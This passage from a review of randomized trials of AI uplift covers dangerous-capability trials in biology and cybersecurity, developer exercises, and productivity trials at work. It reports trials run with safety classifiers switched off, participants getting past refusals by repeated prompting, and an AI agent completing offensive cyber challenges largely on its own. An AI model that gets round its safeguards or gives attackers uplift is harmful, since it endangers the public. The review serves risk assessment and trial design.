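Here $y$ is the trial's result on a logarithmic scale, $\mu$ is the average effect across all trials that researchers might have run, $b$ is the difference between this trial's true effect and that average, and $e$ is chance error. One trial provides no information about the typical size of $b$, so researchers have to assume it. Anyone who treats the trial's interval as an interval for $\mu$ has assumed that $b$ is zero. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) stresses that the assumption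 about the typical size of $b$ matters more when there are few studies, and needs especially good justification when there is only one.

METR's estimate is 0.174 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.08. Collections of medical and economic trials suggest standard deviations for $b$ of about 0.22 and 0.31. If the true value is 0.25, the standard error for the average effect is

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.26.$$

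The 95% interval for the average effect then runs from 29% less time to twice as long. The probability that AI slows programmers down on average falls from about 98% to 75%, and under other reasonable assumptions it is between 66% and 79%. In a new trial with different programmers, the true effect could be from 42% less time to 2.4 times as long, even if the AI had not improved.

Medical treatments and economic programmes are only a rough guide to how much the effects of AI vary. But the calculation shows why a later trial that finds a speed-up needn't contradict METR's. A much larger trial of the same programmers would hardly improve the estimate of the average effect across settings, since even unlimited data would leave a standard error of 0.25. Ten trials in different settings, each as precise as METR's, would reduce it to about 0.08.

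### What to register and report

Researchers can adjust an analysis in many ways after seeing the results, so the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include publishing a plan before collecting data. The plan should name one primary outcome, the expected direction and size of the effect, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. It should also set the scoring rules, the subgroups, and the reasons for excluding people or stopping early. Researchers should measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups.

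When no earlier study shows how large an effect to expect, the guidelines suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 80% power and the stricter 0.5% threshold, detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 165 to 295 people per group. Testing whether the effect differs between subgroups takes about four times as many people as testing the main effect.

The report should give the effect in its original units with a 95% interval and an exact p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the AI had no effect. For trials of teams or classes, it should include the intraclass correlation, which other researchers need for their own power calculations. Under the guidelines, the intention-to-treat effect is the main result and the complier effect is a secondary check. Under the same guidelines, researchers should also report harms, every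 exclusion, any support from AI companies, and all departures from the plan, and share anonymised data and code.

Researchers can legitimately depart from their plan if they do so before they know which group did better and explain why. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test because too few people had finished for it to be reliable. They also lowered the amount of harmless virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount, because they had given participants too little material. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, and reported them.

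Publishing a full protocol is harder for misuse studies because the details could help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registries and have independent experts review each plan before data collection. Outsiders still could not check the details, but a developer could no longer choose its threshold after seeing the result.

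## Trials of uplift in dangerous capabilities

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials of dangerous capabilities have them work with a harmless virus, solve biology problems on a computer, hack practice targets or write plans instead. In 2024, RAND detected no difference between biological attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans that other teams wrote with the internet alone. OpenAI gave similar planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students that year. Participants who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Later trials are larger or use stronger models, and their results seem to conflict.

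### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants had to work out for themselves how to use it and which materials they needed.

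The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants took the same four-hour course on language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the comparison shows the effect of access to AI, not of training. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing, so the people who judged success didn't know who had used AI.

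In Active Site's trial, the primary outcome was completing all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), which only four people with AI and five without it did. The nonprofit's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
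| Producing virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which the usual two-sided test would roughly double. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The difference becomes significant if we count only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding the others can bias the comparison.

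Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets stuck early also misses every later step, so a few people can shift many of the comparisons. Under a model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The pooled Bayesian estimate for finishing the whole core sequence was a 1.3-fold increase, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI probably helped novices make progress, but the trial can't show whether it helped more of them finish.

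In the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong materials for assembling DNA, which may explain why the help was uneven. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to get it right. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

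### A pilot study at Los Alamos

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published a much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one person without it. If AI had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

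The study's advice on design is more useful than its numbers. The Los Alamos team recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. But such a task can be too hard even with AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, where almost nobody finished in either group. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the team's other suggestion, which is to split the task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. This would show where AI helps, but not how many people could complete the whole sequence.

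### Why results on a computer can look so different

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a far larger effect. It compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

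The sample was small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the multiple-choice and written problems. They switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Another 47 people who could program did the long coding tasks, usually one each. Most people doing the written problems earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist when the work was hard.

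The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar effect on written laboratory protocols. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet.

These findings can be consistent with the laboratory result. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and people plan each step correctly 80% of the time without AI and 90% with it. The share of flawless plans then rises from 11% to 35%. But suppose carrying out the plan also takes a manual skill that only one novice in ten acquires in the time allowed, with or without AI. Success in the laboratory then rises from 1.1% to 3.5%. In a trial with 76 people per group, that is about one success against three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. AI roughly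 triples success in both settings, but a trial of this size could detect the effect only in the written plans.

The true effect may also be smaller in the laboratory than on written problems. A written problem usually describes the situation in the right technical terms, so a novice can pass it straight to a model. At the bench, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

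A gain on written problems supports the claim that AI gives novices knowledge they lacked, but it doesn't show that they could use it. A laboratory trial tests this directly, but only for a few tasks and usually with a wide margin of error. Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by having novices write plans for a harmless procedure, half of them with AI, and having technicians carry out the plans without knowing which ones were written with AI. If the technicians succeeded with the AI-assisted plans but the novices who wrote them could not carry them out, the obstacle would be manual skill, not planning.

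### A cybersecurity trial and its sequel

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three practice attacks, each a chain of challenges. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

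Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, though this difference was also not significant. The comparison includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the AI group's average time would rise even if AI had made every individual faster.

The trial's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published a month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. This tested AI working almost alone, not uplift, but the user's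 skill hardly matters when a model can do the whole task. No one defended the practice targets, so the result doesn't show that a novice could break into a well-defended network.

### Developers' own trials

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed an uplift trial for only one of seven major developers, Anthropic. This was the two-day weapon-planning trial mentioned earlier, whose control group had only the internet. When Anthropic published its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out the level of uplift at which its policy required stricter safeguards, so it applied those safeguards.

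Anthropic has since published several more exercises in its system cards. Those in the table are all from 2026, and most of their participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise.

| Exercise and model | Who had the model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for recreating a virus, Mythos Preview | 12 people | 6 with the internet only; 10 with Opus 4.6 | Significantly better than the internet only, but no complete plan |
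| Catastrophic scenario, Mythos Preview | 10 people | Graders' judgement | No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work |
| Catastrophic scenario, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | Teams' own ratings | Moderate to high uplift reported, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Defence against a crop disease, Mythos 5 | Three generalist teams | Three specialist teams, also with the model | Two generalist teams beat all the specialists |
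| The same defence task, Mythos 5.1 | Three generalist teams | Two specialist teams, also with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

Only the first exercise includes a control group without AI. Anthropic graded those plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans averaged 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. An earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the group with its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours of work, which could explain its better result, as could chance, with ten people per group. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0.

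The crop disease exercises were meant to test whether the model could stand in for specialist knowledge. After the second, Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap", partly because graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five teams, that is weak evidence. Every team used AI, so the size of the gap without it is unknown. In the first exercise, the teams took 16 hours to do work that graders guessed would have taken 72.5 working days without AI. The implied speed-up of about 36 times also lacks a measured baseline, and depends entirely on that guess.

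*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. It objects that this may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the conclusion.

### From volunteers to attackers

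Even a precise trial doesn't measure risk, because attackers differ from volunteers. An attacker may work for years, bring in skilled helpers and care far more about succeeding, so a trial with students can understate what AI makes possible. A trial can also overstate it. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret.

It isn't clear whether novices or experts gain more. The estimates in the cyber trial were larger for novices, but Anthropic found that on scientific tasks in chemistry, Mythos 5 was more useful to people who already knew more. In a live hacking contest, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that skilled people wrote better prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Researchers should therefore recruit people at several levels of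 skill and report the effect at each level. They should also pay a substantial bonus for success. In a discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one reader suggested that randomising about 100 experts would deal with the differences between them. Randomisation would make the groups comparable on average, but with 50 experts in each, the trial would have 80% power only to detect effects of at least about 0.56 standard deviations.

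Paying people to attend can also hide AI's effect on whether they keep trying. In the cyber trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Without AI, a would-be attacker might give up where a paid volunteer keeps trying. To measure this, researchers could let people leave at any time without losing pay and count how many carry on.

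A trial usually tests one method of causing harm, but an attacker can choose among many. Suppose there are five methods of reaching the same goal, and a novice has a 2% chance of success with each. AI raises the chance to 20% for one method and doesn't affect the others. A trial of one method chosen at random would miss this increase four times out of five, but an attacker might find the method that AI helps with.

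Testing only part of a method can overstate how much AI helps. If AI raises success in the laboratory from 10% to 20%, but only one attacker in ten gets that far, overall success rises by just one percentage point. Researchers can test several methods and, where it is safe, include the stages before and after the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose checking that results on a stand-in task predict results on similar tasks, with an $R^2$ above 0.25. This is a low threshold, because a stand-in that barely met it would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

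People's skill with AI will also change. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though pictures of their work might have helped the models spot mistakes. The trial probably understates what the same models could do for more experienced users. But more use alone may not be enough, since the heaviest users were not detectably better at growing cells. Researchers can train people until they pass a test of skill with AI, or bring them back a year later. Anthropic instead paired biologists with experts in using language models. In a controlled trial, the people without AI would need partners too, or the measured effect would include the benefit of working in pairs.

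Whether to switch safeguards off depends on the claim the trial is meant to support. Leaving them on underestimates the uplift for attackers who can get around them, and switching them off overestimates it for people who can't. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. But in the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Even with safeguards off, a model may still refuse a few requests, as Anthropic's test version of Mythos 5.1 did.

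A trial with three groups would measure both how much a model could help people and how much its safeguards reduce that help. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 13% with the safeguarded model and 25% with the same model without safeguards. The model could then raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, of which the safeguards prevent 12.

### How to read the null result

Some readers of the laboratory trial see it as evidence that the present risk is low. In a post published by METR, a researcher who helped run the trial writes that it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of risk. Experts and forecasters had predicted a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out an effect that large.

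Critics can point first to the trial's low statistical power, discussed in the previous section. A doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, lies just inside the trial's interval. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its later model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It bases that conclusion on its own capability assessments and cites no controlled laboratory trial.

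A small average effect can also hide large gains for a few people. Suppose 2% of novices are unusually good at using AI, and that AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 60%. Their gains would raise the average success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. A group of 77 would contain one or two such people, who could matter more for misuse than everyone else.

A small number of capable people probably account for many of the trial's successes. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, we would expect about two people in each group to have completed all three core tasks, but five did without AI and four did with it. Nine people are too few to show what AI adds for people like them.

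The null result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is a reason to lower estimates of risk from those models, but not to relax safeguards on later ones. It is not direct evidence about trained biologists.

The METR post recommends running large trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This would work only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's estimate for one leading biology benchmark. It also took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and the author considers skilled staff scarcer than money. The post argues that adding another model to a trial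 costs little, but splitting the same participants among more models would reduce statistical power that was already too low. The post also urges researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, although these trials will be harder to design.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores between trials. They would fit a regression to past trials and run a new one when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This could eventually save time, but there are too few trials today to fit the regression reliably. Predictions would also have to be specific to a type of task, because models of the same generation produced a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer problems but no detectable gain in finishing the laboratory tasks.

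### A threshold that a trial can settle

Developers' thresholds often use words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which people can interpret to suit the result. But for the virus planning trial, Anthropic decided in advance to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. A trial can show whether the average fell below 1.8, but that number is hard to connect to danger. If each failure occurred independently 10% of the time, which gives an average of 1.8, about 15% of plans would contain none. An average could also obscure a few excellent plans among many poor ones. The share of plans with no critical failures would be a better measure, and comparing it with the control group's share would show how much the model contributed.

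For novices in a laboratory, a developer could write:

> We will apply [named safeguards] unless a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that the model raises the share of novices who complete [harmless stand-in task] within eight weeks by less than 5 percentage points. We will compare novices who use the model without safeguards to novices who use the internet without AI. All participants will first pass a test of skill with AI. The result will expire after six months, or when we release a model that scores more than [margin] higher on [benchmark].

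This rule depends only on the upper confidence limit for the effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the one-sided 95% upper limit was between 5 and 6 percentage points, so with a threshold of 5 points the models would narrowly have failed and the safeguards would have applied. With a threshold of 10 points, the models would have passed. The 5-point threshold is only an example, and the developer or a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept and set the threshold before seeing the data.

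The rule also removes the advantage of running a small trial. If nobody succeeded in either of two groups of ten, the upper limit would still be more than 20 points, and the safeguards would apply.

With a single threshold, a tiny difference in results can decide whether a model is treated as safe or dangerous. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers commit in advance to several levels, so that partial evidence leads to some added caution. Here, a developer might strengthen filters if the upper limit is between 5 and 15 points, and restrict the model to vetted users if it is above 15. A separate rule should cover trained biologists, since a model could pass the test with novices and still help a specialist. The developer could file both rules in the kind of confidential registry described in the previous section.

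## Trials of productivity at work

Productivity trials can study real workers doing their usual tasks, which misuse trials cannot. But workers who are used to AI may refuse to give it up for a study. This happened to METR between its first and second trials with software developers.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list bugs to fix and features to add in open-source projects they already worked on. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. The effect was the percentage change in the time they reported spending:

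$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1.$$

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool for 136 of them, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

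The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI could not appear to raise productivity by leading them to split their work into more pieces. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. The tasks done with AI turned out to be slightly harder, which would have exaggerated the slowdown. Adjusting for the developers' own predictions reduced the difference in average times from 34% to 19%.

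Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's unreliability. With only 16 developers, the study could not show how much each one mattered.

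This result comes from programmers who knew their code unusually well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is not evidence that current AI slows programmers down. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that even early-2025 AI might have saved a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and the same task-by-task randomization. The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom were also in the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

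Each result on its own is consistent with no effect. If we treat the two trials as independent, the change from tasks taking 19% longer to taking 18% less time is bigger than chance would usually produce. However, only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have submitted different kinds of task the second time. The gap between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance.

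METR considered the new figures unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

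An invented example shows how this shrinks the measured speed-up.

| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six small fixes | 2 | 1.8 |
| Four new features | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, six of them small fixes, and AI cuts the total time from 32 hours to 18.8, a saving of 41%. If the developer submits only the small fixes, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Random assignment is still fair for those six tasks, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the other four. If four developers in ten do this and the rest submit everything, the measured saving is 35%. The bias grows if the developers who refuse to join are those who gain most from AI.

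Unfinished tasks cause a different problem, because they make the two groups of tasks differ after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Suppose five tasks would take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours without AI, and five similar tasks take half as long with it. AI then halves the average from four hours to two. If the developer abandons the ten-hour task, the average without AI falls to 2.5 hours, and the measured saving falls from 50% to 20%. Adjusting for each task's predicted length can correct part of this error.

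Developers who used several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI has halved the developer's working time but delayed the task's completion by ten minutes.

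METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This is plausible because withheld tasks, refusals and unfinished tasks would all tend to hide AI's benefits, though timing errors could bias the estimates in either direction. The developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong.

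*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% overall. This suggests that the developers' expectations were somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap. TFD also estimated a speed-up of about 20% in a deliberately high scenario, which assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. Nobody has data on the missing tasks, so the 20% figure should not be read as a corrected estimate.

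### Ways to repair the design

METR listed several ways to continue its research. Three of them keep a randomised comparison.

| Redesign | What it repairs | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| A short, intense experiment, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to give up AI for a few days and follow the rules | Long projects don't fit, and people have little time to learn a new tool |
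| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | The result depends on the researchers' choice of task, and people lose the advantage of knowing their own code |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Nobody has to risk losing AI on one particular task | More people may refuse, because they could lose AI for everything, and the trial needs more developers |

Randomising by developer rather than by task makes a trial much less precise. In a trial with 57 developers and 800 tasks, each developer does about 14 tasks. If differences between developers account for 30% of the variation in results, the formula for cluster randomisation shows that the 800 tasks provide only as much information as about 163 independent ones. Randomising task by task avoids most of this loss.

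A fixed task seems the best of the three designs for measuring speed-up, provided that researchers repeat the trial with several tasks. METR chose this design for its 2026 comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Its eight-hour limit counted only active human time, not time spent waiting for an agent. Every participant had an AI, which makes recruitment easier but leaves the total effect of AI unmeasured.

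### Coding assistants at three companies

A company can avoid some of METR's recruitment problems because it decides who gets a licence. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within weeks, in random order.

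At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. Microsoft ended the trial in April because developers in the control group were asking for access.

Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the complier effect. Using Copilot raised the number of pull requests developers completed each week by 26% (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). The intention-to-treat effect at Microsoft and Accenture was 4.7% and not statistically significant.

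At Microsoft, assignment to Copilot raised output by 3.9%, far below the 26% estimate, largely because it raised use by only about 18 percentage points on average over the whole trial. Dividing the increase in output by the increase in use gives a complier effect of about 22%. The 26% estimate also includes the manufacturer and gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. Offering Copilot in 2022 would have raised output by much less than 26%, though wider use would have brought the two figures closer together.

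The estimates for the individual companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture also ran an earlier trial but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Microsoft owns Copilot and employs two of the researchers, but the team reported this unfavourable result.

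Evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers ran nearly twice as many builds (attempts to turn code into a working program), but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have accepted suggestions and then run the code to find mistakes.

Newer employees at Microsoft seemed to gain more from Copilot. Their pull requests rose by 39%, compared with 13% for people who had been there longer, but this difference could be due to chance. The newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot and keep using it.

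### Trials in other jobs

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials outside software, which covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Half of them received Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Over six months, the people assigned to it spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group. Time in meetings did not change, perhaps because people can't shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement.

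Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also estimate that people who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. That figure is probably too high because it comes from dividing the 1.3 hours by the difference in regular use, which attributes lighter users' savings to regular users. More than 90% of the people offered the assistant used it at least once, and dividing by that share gives about 1.4 hours. The researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know whether people used the saved time productively.

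Customer service offers better measures of quality. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Alibaba in which an AI assistant suggested to agents what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher ratings. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the agents were probably no better at solving problems.

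The agents with the lowest ratings before the trial gained most. The top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers returning. Ni and colleagues compared top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't, so the decline wasn't just a return to normal after a lucky period. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat while handling others, which may have disrupted a routine that worked well. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of a phased rollout to 5,172 support agents, found a similar pattern. Agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, but quality declined slightly among the most skilled.

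Alibaba later tested an AI that handled simple chats itself while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who had this system with 345 who didn't. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat that the AI could handle. Workers were fairly good at rescuing a chat when the AI couldn't solve the problem, but less so when the customer was already annoyed.

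The workers who supervised the AI also gave more attention to their other chats, and those chats improved. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the comparison chats would have improved too, making the AI look worse than it was. The workers' other chats made up over 90% of the total, so average quality hardly changed.

Trials with doctors most commonly test AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group among doctors assigned a scribe called Nabla (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Among those assigned Microsoft's DAX Copilot, it fell by 1.7%, which could have been due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of appointments. If Nabla's whole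 effect came from those appointments, it cut the time spent writing notes for them by about a third. Doctors reported that the notes from both scribes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

AI can also help people do work they weren't trained for. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested 673 IT apprentices at German vocational schools. Access to AI raised their performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices did worst without AI, and among apprentices who knew more about AI.

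*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, compared AI-assisted workers with experts as well as with unassisted colleagues, which most trials don't do. Management consultants did data science tasks outside their expertise, using ChatGPT after training in how to use it. They scored higher than colleagues without ChatGPT but lower than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. An employer considering giving such work to consultants needs the comparison with data scientists, because scoring higher than unassisted colleagues may not be good enough.

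### Why measures of productivity disagree

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on AI coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study uses only five. Even for the same person, productivity can rise on one measure and fall on another, as in this invented example of a programmer's 40-hour week.

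| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features finished | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Hours per feature | 4 | 3.3 | −17% |
| Pull requests | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Features that work first time | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Working features delivered | 9 | 9 | 0% |

The number of pull requests rises more than the other measures because the programmer now splits some features into several pull requests. Time per feature isn't affected by this splitting, but it doesn't count the extra faulty features. If only working features have value, the week's output is worth the same as before. It is worth less if colleagues have to repair the faulty features, because there are now three instead of one.

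In METR's first trial, for example, AI slowed developers down, but counting lines of code would have shown a clear gain. When developers could use AI, tasks took 19% longer, and they wrote 47% more lines of code for every hour they had expected a task to take. They therefore wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked.

This is one reason the 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found doesn't contradict METR's result. The two trials also tested different tools on different kinds of developers. Even a real time saving may not increase an output count. An 18% cut in time per task lets people do 22% more tasks in the same hours, but only if they spend all the saved time on similar tasks and nothing else holds them up.

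Code review often delays code changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a non-randomised study of 718 firms adopting AI, found that coding productivity rose by more than software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that measures only the person who writes the code would miss this extra work for reviewers.

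Value is the hardest outcome to measure, but some businesses can approximate it with sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes trials of seven uses of AI on an online shopping platform, including customer service and product matching. Columbia Business School reports that AI raised sales by up to 16.3%, while prices and staffing stayed the same. That is the largest of the seven results, so chance may have inflated it. Total sales would have risen by less if the products with AI-written descriptions took customers from other products on the platform. The trials randomised customers and products, so they measure AI's value to the platform but not whether it made any worker more productive.

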